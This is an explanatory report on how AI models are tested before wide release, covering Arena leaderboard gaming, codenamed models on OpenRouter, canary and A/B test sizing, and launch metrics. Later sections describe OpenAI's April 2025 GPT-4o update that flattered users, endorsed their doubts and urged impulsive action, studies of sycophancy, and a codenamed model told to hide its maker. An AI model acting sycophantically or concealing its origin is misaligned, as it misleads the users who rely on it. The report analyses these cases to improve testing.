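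### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and Arena's reply

Singh and colleagues examined data on two million comparisons and found that providers used private tests heavily. In samples collected from January to March 2025, shortly before Meta released its Llama 4 models, they identified 27 private variants from Meta and ten from Google on the main leaderboard. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies, and they began the study after concluding that Arena was showing Cohere's model to visitors too rarely.

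In their simulation of private testing, the best score among a provider's 20 variants was, on average, about 50 points higher than the score of a single submission. They then tested this on Arena itself by entering two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

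Arena correctly replied that the two identical copies had overlapping error margins. Each margin was about 20 points either way, and chance alone would produce a gap of 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. The experiment is good evidence that small differences in rank mean little, but weaker evidence that providers can gain much from luck.

Arena also objected that the simulated gain depended on how much the researchers had assumed variants would differ. It calculated that 50 tests with 3,000 votes each would raise the best score by about 11 points, and that the excess would fall towards zero as new votes arrived. The multiplier in the table gives a similar figure of about 14 points. Arena's estimate is compatible with the simulated 50 points if it measures mostly luck and the simulation also includes real differences between variants. Arena approves of providers using votes to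 find their best model. That is fair if visitors' votes are a good guide to quality, but that is disputed.

The two sides also disagreed about access to private testing. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories and inferred that only some providers knew they could enter several variants. Arena answered that it had published its policy in March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many models as it had capacity for. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Even when every provider has the same permission, large companies benefit most, because a university group that can afford to train only one model doesn't have 27 variants to enter.

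Private tests also give companies data. When Cohere went from testing one variant to three, its share of Arena's prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. The researchers found that raising Arena's share of a model's training data from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of test questions drawn from the platform, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes. The result still suggests that a company can learn what does well on the test as well as what its customers prefer.

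After the dispute, Arena made its rules on multiple variants explicit and began marking more scores as provisional. It did not adopt the paper's two most important proposals, which were to publish every score, including those of variants that the provider abandons, and to set a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time. Arena has the stronger argument about the size of the lucky gain. The critics are right that every score should be published, because a reader who sees one good score can't tell whether the provider entered one model or chose from 27.

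### Llama 4 Maverick: testing one model and releasing another

An Arena rating applies only to the version people voted on, however recent or numerous the votes. In April 2025 Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick, but the model tested on Arena was a different version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Anyone who downloaded Maverick because of its rating therefore got a different model from the one voters had rated.

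Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could judge the answers for themselves. It also added the downloadable version to the site to rate it separately. Under its new rules, Arena lets a provider list a model up to two weeks before public release only if the provider confirms in writing that the listed model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it has tested the public version.

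A written promise is easy to check when the weights are public and harder when the provider hosts the model. The tested and released versions can also differ even if the weights are the same, because Arena lets providers choose a system prompt for the test. A customer who uses the model without that prompt may get answers in a different style. A team that wants its result to apply to the release should launch with the same weights, prompt and settings it tested.

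### Four codenames on OpenRouter

Codenamed models on developer platforms have become common. Xi (2026), in *Auditing Anonymous AI Models*, counted 20 such releases from nine companies in 2025 and 2026, including early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1. Four of the best known in 2026 came from Chinese companies:

| Codename | First day | Maker and model | When the maker came forward | A wrong guess | What users learned about their prompts |
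|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pony Alpha | 6 February | Z.ai, GLM-5 | February | Claude Sonnet 5 | The maker logs them and may use them to improve the model |
| Hunter Alpha | 11 March | Xiaomi, MiMo-V2-Pro | 18 March | DeepSeek V4 | The same |
| Elephant Alpha | 13 April | Ant Group, Ling-2.6-flash | 21 April | A well-known technology giant's new model | The maker may log them and use them to improve the model |
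| Ox Alpha | 20 August | Z.ai, GLM-5.3-Flash | 26 August | A Microsoft model | The maker keeps them but does not train on them |

Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, is a Beijing company that makes the GLM models. Its report on Pony Alpha, *GLM-5* (2026), argues that hiding the brand made the feedback "pure and unbiased" and helped the model overcome geopolitical prejudice. The report's own figures weaken this claim. Of the users who guessed which model it was, about 45% correctly said GLM-5, while 25% said Claude Sonnet 5, 20% DeepSeek and 10% Grok. Those who guessed GLM-5 knew or suspected the brand, and those who thought they were using an unreleased Claude had a different brand in mind.

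The timing of Pony Alpha's release led some people to guess correctly that it was GLM-5. Two days after it appeared, davedean (2026), in *Identifying Pony Alpha*, suspected GLM-5 because Z.ai was expected to release that model within the month and OpenAI and Anthropic had just released models of their own. According to the Hugging Face article *GLM-5: China's First Public AI Company Ships a Frontier Model*, Pony Alpha also identified itself as GLM in reply to certain prompts.

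Such self-descriptions can mislead. DZRH's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4* reports that Hunter Alpha called itself "a Chinese AI model primarily trained in Chinese" in a test by the news agency Reuters. The description was true, but it fitted the popular theory that Hunter Alpha was DeepSeek's next model. Xiaomi then claimed it as an "early internal test build" of MiMo-V2-Pro, according to RTHK (2026). The leader of Xiaomi's team had previously worked at DeepSeek.

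Makers have since become more careful. The research firm CTGT found that Ox Alpha's system prompt instructed it not to reveal where it came from (described in The Next Web's *The stealth model that beat DeepSeek belongs to Zhipu*). Xi reports that users tried about 300 times to make the model name its maker and got no credible answer.

Token counts were harder to disguise. Each family of models has its own way of splitting text into tokens, and OpenRouter reports how many tokens a prompt used. Xi sent the same texts to Ox Alpha and to known models. Ox Alpha's count was always exactly 75 tokens higher than GLM-5.3's, for both short questions and long passages. A hidden system prompt of fixed length would cause this if both models split text the same way. The difference was similarly steady for three unrelated models on short questions, but not on longer texts. Such coincidences may explain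 why another analysis of Ox Alpha's tokens pointed to Microsoft.

Other people have tried to identify anonymous models from the wording of error messages or by asking for a drawing. Willison has used pictures of pelicans riding bicycles, because each model family has a recognisable style. A provider that plans an anonymous test should expect a determined user to identify the model within days, and should treat opinions from the first day as less influenced by the brand than those from the last.

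The makers of these four models all identified themselves, but other makers may not. One model in Xi's list had stayed anonymous for more than eight months. The tested version may also differ from the release, as it did on Arena. Ox Alpha accepted about 1.05 million tokens of text at once during the test, while the released version, GLM-5.3-Flash, accepted 1.31 million.

### What happens to the prompts

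OpenRouter's *Stealth Program End User License Agreement* (2026), updated in September, states that users get free access to these models in return for their content. If a model's listing mentions training, the maker receives and keeps everything that users send. OpenRouter replaces each user's identity with a code and forbids makers to identify users, but this gives little protection to someone whose name is in a prompt, since the maker also receives any personal data the prompt contains.

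OpenRouter's page for the model, *Ox Alpha* (2026), stated both during the test and after Z.ai came forward that the provider retained prompts and answers but did not use them for training. A viral video wrongly claimed that the maker kept nothing, and Le Recul's *Une IA anonyme a récolté le code de milliers de développeurs* (2026) pointed out that the page contradicted it. These terms were better than those given to users of the other three models, though they included no promise to delete data.

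For six days, users had to accept that promise without knowing which company had made it. The Next Web's *A free AI model is winning over developers* called this a barrier for European businesses, because data protection law requires them to have a contract with a named company before that company processes personal data for them. The article advised testing Ox Alpha "with nothing that matters". This advice can be hard to follow with a coding agent, which may send whole files without the developer choosing each one.

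A rollback can take an anonymous model offline in minutes, but it does not end the permanent, irrevocable licence to their content that users give OpenRouter under the September agreement. Someone who would not have sent code to Xiaomi or Z.ai learns who received it only after sending it. A provider could avoid much of this problem by deleting the prompts by a stated date, or by letting users ask for deletion once it has revealed its name.

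### What votes and developer traffic can show

Arena's votes are good evidence of which answer people prefer when they see two side by side. The hypothetical company could enter its old model and the version with shorter answers, and learn within a few thousand votes whether voters prefer the shorter ones. To keep the result reliable, it should decide beforehand how many variants to enter, and test the winner again before quoting a score. But visitors to Arena are not a sample of the company's ten million users, and most votes reflect a quick reading, so a voter may well prefer a short answer about two medicines without noticing that it leaves out a warning.

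Developers on OpenRouter use a model for longer and more realistic work. If they keep returning to it, it is probably useful to them, though this is hard to judge while the model is free. Ox Alpha processed about 23.2 trillion tokens in a week, twice as many as its nearest rival, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026), which also notes that this figure does not count users or successful tasks. A less reliable model can even rank higher, because an agent that fails and tries again uses more tokens than one that succeeds at once. Elephant Alpha's makers advertised how few tokens it needed, so a ranking by tokens would understate its value. The share of developers who keep using a model once they have to pay for it would be a much better measure.

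Traffic on this scale, which a few hundred trusted testers could not create, is a good test of whether the service can cope. Z.ai ran Ox Alpha on Chinese-made chips and described this as its first attempt to use a cluster of them under heavy traffic.

Testing in either venue reveals little about a model's safety. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 conversations, there is only about a 10% chance that it will do so in 1,000 votes. If it does, the rating records at most one lost comparison. OpenRouter has enough traffic for rare failures to occur, but finding them requires searching the logs, which only the maker and the platform can do. The conversations are also a poor sample for testing safety. The agreement forbids users from submitting health or financial information or trying to get around a model's safeguards, so users who obey it will not run the most important safety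 tests.

CTGT's targeted test of Ox Alpha found restrictions that developers using the model to write software had little chance of discovering, even over trillions of tokens. The firm sent pairs of sensitive and neutral prompts and found that the model answered questions about Xinjiang and Taiwan much as an American model would, but on questions about Xi Jinping it was as restricted as the most censored model the firm had tested. Seven topics accounted for nearly all of the difference.

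A company should finish its safety tests before it puts a model on a public platform under a codename. Users will rely on the model's answers as they would on those of a released model, but they cannot look up its safety documents because its maker is not named.

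## Sizing the canary and the A/B test

After volunteers and strangers have tried a model, the provider tests it on its own customers. The number of customers and the length of the test determine which faults the provider can find. Suppose the hypothetical company's users hold ten million conversations a day. A 1% canary would then cover 100,000 of them.

### Waiting for a rare failure

If the new version gives a dangerous answer in a fraction p of conversations, the chance of at least one such answer in n conversations is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, this reaches 95% at about n = 3/p. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations therefore has a 95% chance of appearing within about 300,000 conversations, or three days of the canary.

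The wait is longer if the company misses some cases, rising to five days with a detector that catches 60% of them. A single case may also fail to convince anyone. For a 95% chance of catching at least three, the company needs about 6.3/p conversations, which takes more than six days even with a perfect detector.

The same arithmetic limits what a clean canary can prove. If n conversations contain no failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). After one clean day the limit is 3 in 100,000, which would mean up to 300 dangerous answers a day once everyone has the update. Three clean days lower that to 100 a day.

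A small sample can look like a good result because it has too few trials for rare failures to appear. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes an experiment that scheduled failures at several rates, but the three lowest rates produced none because there were too few trials. The researchers then built a second test that guaranteed a failure. Providers can likewise provoke rare failures offline.

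Running the same prompt many times can also expose rare failures. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) reports that when Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, answered each prompt in a safety set five times, 771 prompts produced at least one unsafe answer. That number rose to 1,554 with 150 answers per prompt, although the overall share of unsafe answers stayed near 7.5%. If the canary produces a borderline answer, the company will probably learn more by rerunning that conversation 100 times than by waiting for another user to ask the same thing.

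### Comparing the new version with the old

A dangerous answer from the new version does not show that the update caused it, because the old version may give such answers too. The company needs a control group, here another 1% of users who keep the old version. The number of conversations needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the old rate and p₂ the new one. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so an update that changes nothing has a 5% chance of causing a false alarm. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting a change of this size if it is real.

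Suppose the update raises the share of conversations with a thumbs-down from 2.0% to 2.1%. The first term is 7.85, the bracket is 0.0402 and the squared difference is 0.000001, so each group needs about 315,000 conversations.

| Change | Conversations per group | Time with 1% of users in each group | Time with 25% in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down, 2.0% to 2.1% | 315,000 | 3 days | 3 hours |
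| Harm, 10 to 20 per 100,000 | 235,000 | 2 days | 2 hours |
| Harm, 1 to 2 per 100,000 | 2.35 million | 23.5 days | 23 hours |
| Harm, 1 to 1.5 per 100,000 | 7.85 million | 78.5 days | 3 days |

The canary can detect a 5% increase in complaints in three days but needs more than three weeks to detect a doubling of the rarest harm. If a team ends its test as soon as the main measure gives a clear result, it will usually know almost nothing about rare harms.

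The company could detect the doubling in about 16 days instead of 23.5 by using everyone else as the control group. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a system at Uber that instead keeps the two groups the same size at every stage, to avoid Simpson's paradox, in which pooling different sets of data creates or reverses a difference. Suppose the new version gets 1% of users on Friday and 50% on Saturday, and people complain more at weekends. Nearly all of the new version's data then comes from Saturday, so it looks worse than the old one even if the two are equally good.

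Regression adjustment can also shorten a test by removing variation that other information explains. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) shows this for a canary test at a video-streaming company. A chat company could adjust for how often each person gave a thumbs-down before the test. This would do little to help detect a harm that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, because past behaviour hardly predicts it.

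### Many conversations from one user

The company should assign whole accounts to the new version rather than single messages or conversations. If it sent each message to the new version with a 1% probability, someone who wrote 50 messages would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one answer from the new version. People would switch between versions, and the memory feature could carry the effects of one version into the other.

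A small share of requests can involve a much larger share of users. In August 2025, a bug at Anthropic sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server. Anthropic reports that the bug affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, but about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users were affected much more than others.

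Even with assignment by account, one person's conversations are not independent, because some people click thumbs-down far more readily than others. If m conversations from one user have a pairwise correlation of ρ, they count as only m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. Suppose each of the 100,000 canary users has one conversation a day and ρ is 0.1. A week's 700,000 conversations then count as about 440,000, and the thumbs-down test takes four days instead of three.

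Adding users therefore helps more than adding days. In this example, two weeks of the canary give as much information as about 610,000 independent conversations, while one week with twice as many users gives as much as 875,000. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, found the same pattern in LinkedIn's experiments. A test on 10% of users for one week gave a more precise result than a test on 5% for two weeks, although most colleagues they polled had expected the opposite.

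To correct for correlation, Uber's system divides users at random into groups and recalculates the result, leaving out one group at a time. The more these results vary, the greater the uncertainty. Zhao and colleagues tried this with ten groups on a week of real data that contained no true difference, checking the result every hour. The uncorrected test raised too many false alarms, but the correction reduced them to fewer than 5% of trials.

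Correlation between conversations from the same account can also make a clean canary less reassuring. If a failure depends on a lasting feature of an account, such as its stored memories, 300,000 conversations from 100,000 people may provide little more evidence than one conversation from each person.

### Checking the results every day

The sample-size formula assumes that the team checks the result once, at the end. Few teams wait that long, and each extra check adds a chance of a false positive. Ten equally spaced checks raise the probability of at least one from 5% to about 19%. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) point out in *Always Valid Inference* that someone who keeps testing until the result is significant will always succeed eventually, even if both groups have the same version. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reports a simulation with no real effect and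 a check after every ten respondents. Ordinary tests produced far too many false positives, while tests designed for repeated checking kept the rate below 5%.

The remedy is a sequential test. The one that Johari and colleagues recommend calculates how many times better the data fits a range of possible differences than no difference. The team raises an alarm when this ratio reaches 20. If the two model versions are the same, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the team looks. Commercial testing services, including Adobe's, have adopted such methods. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of Adobe's method on thousands of real experiments.

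Being able to check results during the test requires a larger sample. By Uber's formula, a sequential test with 80% power needs up to about 507,000 conversations per group for the thumbs-down example, or five days of traffic. The company should allow 38 days to detect the doubling of the rare harm.

Large faults show up much sooner. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes two faulty releases at Netflix. The sequential test detected slower video starts after 65 seconds and failed starts after 11 seconds. The company's earlier method would have taken at least 30 minutes. A chat service could detect crashes and delays about as quickly, because every request provides data on them. Dangerous answers are too rare to detect this quickly, and even at Netflix the test took longer for rarely used devices.

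A team that watches more measures also gets more false alarms. With 100 measures tested at the 5% level, a harmless update will set off about five. LinkedIn keeps the 5% level for a handful of key measures and uses a stricter rule for the rest, which limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms to 10%. For severe harms, the hypothetical company should accept more false alarms than this, since reading a few flagged conversations takes little time.

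### Novelty effects and hidden groups

The first days of a test can be misleading even when the sample is large. Xu and colleagues report that the effects of large design changes at LinkedIn often faded as people got used to them. A one-day test also gives too much weight to heavy users, who are the most likely to appear on any given day. LinkedIn therefore advises its teams to run the main comparison for at least a week, and for longer if the effect is still fading. The hypothetical company can plot its results by the number of days since each person first got the new version, and extend the test beyond a week if users like the shorter answers less each day.

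Averages can also hide serious harm to a small group. Suppose 2% of conversations are in Portuguese and the update doubles the thumbs-down rate there, from 2% to 4%. The overall rate rises only from 2.00% to 2.04%, which the 1% canary would need about 19 days to detect. A separate test of the Portuguese conversations needs about 1,140 in each group, which take about 14 hours to collect.

The company should choose such groups before the test and correct for how many there are, because if it searches enough groups afterwards, one will look bad by chance. Wu and Xu propose that a provider set written limits for each group of requests when it changes its serving software. If a breach is minor, the provider logs it. If it is more serious, the provider stops the rollout or sends the affected requests to a safer configuration. For the worst breaches, it returns to the old software.

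Anthropic's problems with Claude Code in spring 2026 show why it matters to look at results separately for different parts of the traffic. Anthropic explained that each of the three changes affected a different part of the traffic at a different time, so their combined effect looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. If the company had looked separately at sessions resumed after an hour's break, it might have noticed sooner that the model was losing its earlier reasoning in those sessions.

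Two versions can have the same average response time even when one's slowest responses are much slower, so Netflix's test compares the whole range of response times. The extra delay matters most to users whose connections are already slow.

### What companies have published

The most detailed accounts of gradual release come from companies that tested ordinary web features. AI developers have published much less. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) and *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) give general advice to builders of language-model applications, but model providers rarely publish figures.

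| Source | Share of users or traffic | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, in Xu and colleagues | 1%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50%, then all | Up to a week at each early step, at least a week at 50% |
| Uber's example, in Zhao and colleagues | 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, then all | One day at each step |
| *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* | 5–10% at first | 24–48 hours |
| *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* | About 10%, then all | Not stated |
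| OpenAI, April 2025 update to GPT-4o | "A small number of our users", then all | About a day for the rollout, none given for the A/B test |
| Anthropic, usual practice in 2025 | Small "canary" groups | Not stated |

A percentage means little without the amount of traffic. At the hypothetical company, 5% of a day's traffic is 500,000 conversations. For an application with 10,000 conversations a day, it is only 500, and even if none of them failed, the true failure rate could still be 0.6%.

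LinkedIn's experience suggests that teams left to themselves plan rollouts poorly. In 2015 its teams used more than 300 different sequences of steps and spent about six days on each step, whether it was a 5% step meant to catch disasters or a 50% step meant to measure the effect. When LinkedIn replayed 484 past experiments under its new rules, 71% reached the 50% step, in a median of 12 days, about half the time they had actually taken.

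OpenAI started rolling out the sycophantic GPT-4o update on a Thursday, finished on Friday, and monitored it over the weekend. That was too fast for any stage to cover a full week or show whether a novelty effect would fade. After the Claude Code problems, Anthropic promised "soak periods" (time for faults to emerge before wider release) and gradual rollouts for changes that might make the model less capable, but again gave no figures. Some updates go to subscribers on a particular plan instead of a percentage of users. OpenAI released an October 2026 update to GPT-6 Pro to "eligible Pro users", so there was no comparable control group unless OpenAI withheld the update from some of those users at random.

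Providers could publish each test's share of traffic and duration without revealing anything about the model. Outsiders could then work out the smallest fault the test was likely to detect.

### A ramp schedule with stopping rules

To decide whether to widen an early test, LinkedIn calculates a risk by multiplying the size of the effect by the share of users the feature affects and the proposed share of traffic. Suppose a metric has changed by 4% and the feature affects half of all users. Going to 10% of traffic gives a risk of 4% × 50% × 10% = 0.2%, while going to 25% gives 0.5%. If the company tolerates 0.3%, it may go to 10% but not to 25%. The formula sets a minimum for both shares so that a terrible effect on a few users still counts.

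The sequential test then gives one of three results: widen access, do not widen it, or wait for more data. If seven days pass without a decision, LinkedIn widens access. It also accepts a 20% chance of wrongly continuing with a risky feature but only a 1% chance of wrongly holding back a safe one. Those settings suit a company that can quickly identify a bad experiment. They are dangerous for rare harms from a language model, because a comparison after seven days at 1% would miss a doubling from 1 to 2 per 100,000 about two times in three, and access would then widen by default.

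For the hypothetical company, this schedule would work better:

| Share on the new version | Question | Minimum time | Do not continue if | Expected cases of a new 1-in-100,000 failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Does it crash, stall or give dangerous answers? | 3 days | Errors or delays rise, or staff trace a dangerous answer to the update | 3 |
| 5% | Do complaints rise, overall or in a chosen group? | 2 days | A sequential test finds a rise | 10 |
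| 25% | Do known rare harms become more common? | 2 days | A test finds a rise or cannot rule out a doubling | 50 |
| 50% | Do the results last for a full week? | 7 days | A key measure gets worse or the benefit disappears | 350 |
| 95% | Do problems build up slowly? | 3 months | The two groups drift apart in a harmful direction | 95 a day |

At each step up to 50%, a control group the same size as the group on the new version stays on the old one. At the last step, the remaining 5% of users are the control group. If the company is worried about capacity, it can add a day at 75% that includes the busiest hours, as LinkedIn does.

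The rule at 25% requires positive evidence of safety, not just the absence of an alarm. Lindon and colleagues use a similar rule at Netflix to end tests that have raised no alarm. They stop when they are confident that any remaining difference is too small to matter. Reaching that confidence takes much longer than spotting a large fault. By their formula, the company needs at least 330,000 response times in each group to show that the share of answers slower than any chosen limit has changed by less than one percentage point.

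A team could also adjust the pace of a rollout as data comes in. Zhao and colleagues added an artificial 5% fault to real Uber data and simulated 200 rollouts with each of several methods. A fixed schedule of 1%, 5%, 20% and 50% took 58 hours on average to find the fault, while a method that exposed as many users as the estimated risk allowed took 44 hours. Raising the second step of the fixed schedule from 5% to 10% saved six hours, but losses then exceeded the set limit in 22% of the simulations instead of 12%. They recommend starting with a fixed schedule because it is easier to understand and control. That is sensible for language models too, since an automatic method can account only for harms that its metrics detect, and those metrics are difficult to choose.

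### What a longer canary costs

When only a statistical comparison can reveal a fault, a smaller canary spreads the harm over more days but does not reduce the number of people harmed. Detecting the doubling takes 2.35 million conversations on the new version, whether they come from 1% of users in three weeks or from 25% in a day. In both cases, the new version causes about 24 extra harmful answers.

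Starting with a small share of users limits how many people encounter a frequent fault while staff work out what is wrong. Suppose 1 in 100 conversations goes badly and the team needs 12 hours to confirm the problem and stop the test. A 1% canary produces 500 bad conversations in that time, and a test on 25% of users produces 12,500. The company should therefore start small, but it gains little by staying small once it has ruled out frequent and severe faults. In Xu and colleagues' example from LinkedIn's business, a feature that cuts revenue by 1% costs more in two weeks at 10% of users than in two days at 50%, and only the larger test can detect the loss.

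Waiting also delays the benefit of a good update. Suppose the new version prevents one ordinary mistake in every 1,000 conversations. Extending the 1% canary from one week to 23.5 days would raise the chance of detecting a doubled harm from about 33% to 80%. But during the extra 16.5 days, the other 99% of conversations would contain about 163,000 mistakes that the update would have prevented.

Suppose also that the update has a 5% chance of doubling the harm, and that after full release the company would take a month to notice, during which the model would give about 3,000 extra harmful answers. The longer canary then prevents about 70 of them on average (5% × 47% × 3,000), so it is worthwhile only if one harmful answer is as bad as about 2,300 ordinary mistakes. Advice that leads to a fatal overdose may be that bad, but an insult probably isn't.

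In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) studied prediction models that are simpler than language models and need regular retraining as their data changes. Removing the canary, and with it the option of rollback, improved the overall score on 11 of 13 data streams when the score penalized a retraining no more than one wrong prediction. But the score treated all wrong predictions as equally bad, so the result is weak evidence about cases where a few errors do most of the harm.

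Under the schedule above, the update reaches 25% of users after five days. Within two more days, the company has enough conversations to detect a doubling in the rate of a harm, even with a sequential test, so it can avoid both a hasty release and a month at 1%.

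## Choosing the measures that decide a launch

Even a test on millions of users will pass a faulty update if nobody measures the fault. The best-documented case is OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which flattered users too much. Users in the A/B test liked it, probably in part for that reason.

### OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update

In its longer account, OpenAI explains that an update to ChatGPT's main model begins as many small training changes, which staff test separately and then combine into one candidate. In the last part of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to write answers like those that score well. The relative weight of the signals therefore affects how the model behaves.

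The April candidate included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked good on its own, but that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Besides flattering people, the new model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

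OpenAI's checks before launch missed this. The offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. The testers who found the model "slightly off" were experienced staff who talk to each new model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". According to OpenAI, this hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. The company launched the update despite the testers' doubts because the A/B results were good.

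The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter account. In it, OpenAI says the problem came from paying too much attention to short-term feedback, and promises to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

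### What the New York Times reported about version HH

Seven months later, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) added details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI's engineers had made many versions of the update and put the few with the best intelligence and safety scores into A/B tests. The winner was known internally as HH. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure for the team that ran ChatGPT. OpenAI's own accounts list "usage patterns" among its A/B test measures but do not mention HH's results.

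OpenAI's and the newspaper's accounts differ on how clear the warning was. The newspaper reported that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in extravagant language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI's statement that testing did not explicitly flag the problem could still be true if the team never formally objected. But if the reporting is right, the testers knew what was wrong before the launch, and the company lacked only a metric for sycophancy and a rule that gave the testers' judgment weight in the launch decision.

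The newspaper also reported that the rollback returned users to a version from late March, called GG, which was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, acknowledged at the time that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. If GG was the control in the A/B test, as seems likely, the test compared two sycophantic models. A fault can grow a little with each update over a series of such tests, so a team should also compare the candidate with a much older snapshot or a fixed limit.

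### What ratings and return visits leave out

Most users never rate anything. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about 0.1% of its replies. Hearts were most common in friendly chat, recommendations and personal writing, often as a warm end to a conversation, so a new version could get much worse at tax questions and lose hardly any hearts. Asking users for ratings produces more of them, but a team may not learn much from them. The chatbot company Chai Research requested a rating for 5% of replies, and 84.3% of the ratings it received were the top mark.

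Users also rate responses before they know how things turned out. If an assistant wrongly confirms a flight booking, the user will be satisfied until they discover the mistake at the airport.

Return visits take longer to measure and can mean opposite things. A person may come back because the assistant fixed a spreadsheet or because they no longer dare to text their partner without help. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found users of the second kind. In one group of conversations, users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages, apparently sent it with little or no change, and came straight back for the next one, often for 50 to 100 exchanges. Judged by engagement alone, these users would appear to be among the most satisfied.

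Chai's experiments show that even measures of engagement can disagree with one another. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, had a chatbot draft several replies and a small second model pick one. They trained the second model on records of user behaviour and ran a 30-day A/B test on new users, with these results compared to a chatbot without it:

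| What the second model learned to predict | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version that lengthened conversations most did the least to bring people back, so a team that measured only conversation length would have picked the wrong model even for its own commercial purpose. The app offers chats with fictional characters, so entertaining people is a reasonable aim, but the researchers did not measure whether anyone was better off after 30 days.

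### People like agreement, and it affects them

Several experiments have since tested how people rate sycophantic answers. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three, with 2,405 participants in total. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with a model that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. In the other two, people imagined themselves in somebody else's conflict and read a single reply.

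Across the three experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the live chat, they also rated their likelihood of returning with similar questions 13% higher. But people who got sycophantic replies were less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 10% in the live chat and by 21% and 28% in the other two experiments. The live chat is the most realistic of the three, so its 10% figure is probably the best guide. The experiments had no neutral model for comparison, and some of the difference in ratings may come from people's dislike of criticism.

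Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. After their sessions, users of the sycophantic chatbot consistently rated the conversation as more helpful than users of the neutral one did. But over the three weeks they reported lower satisfaction with their real-life social contacts, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70. The difference is small, and the researchers had registered this measure as exploratory. Still, a team that looked only at ratings from the end of each chat would have seen a clear improvement and missed the lower social satisfaction.

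In a separate experiment, the same researchers let 500 people try all three styles, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic chatbot, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them.

User ratings can also fail to distinguish a mildly sycophantic model from an extreme one. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini with different system prompts. When a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the default version still ended with the right one 59.6% of the time, compared with 8.7% for a version told to agree with users. Yet 200 people who discussed public policy with the different versions rated these two about equally for respect, trust and satisfaction. A version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time under pressure, but people found it the least respectful and satisfying. The experiment could not show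 whether people disliked the disagreement or the way the model expressed it.

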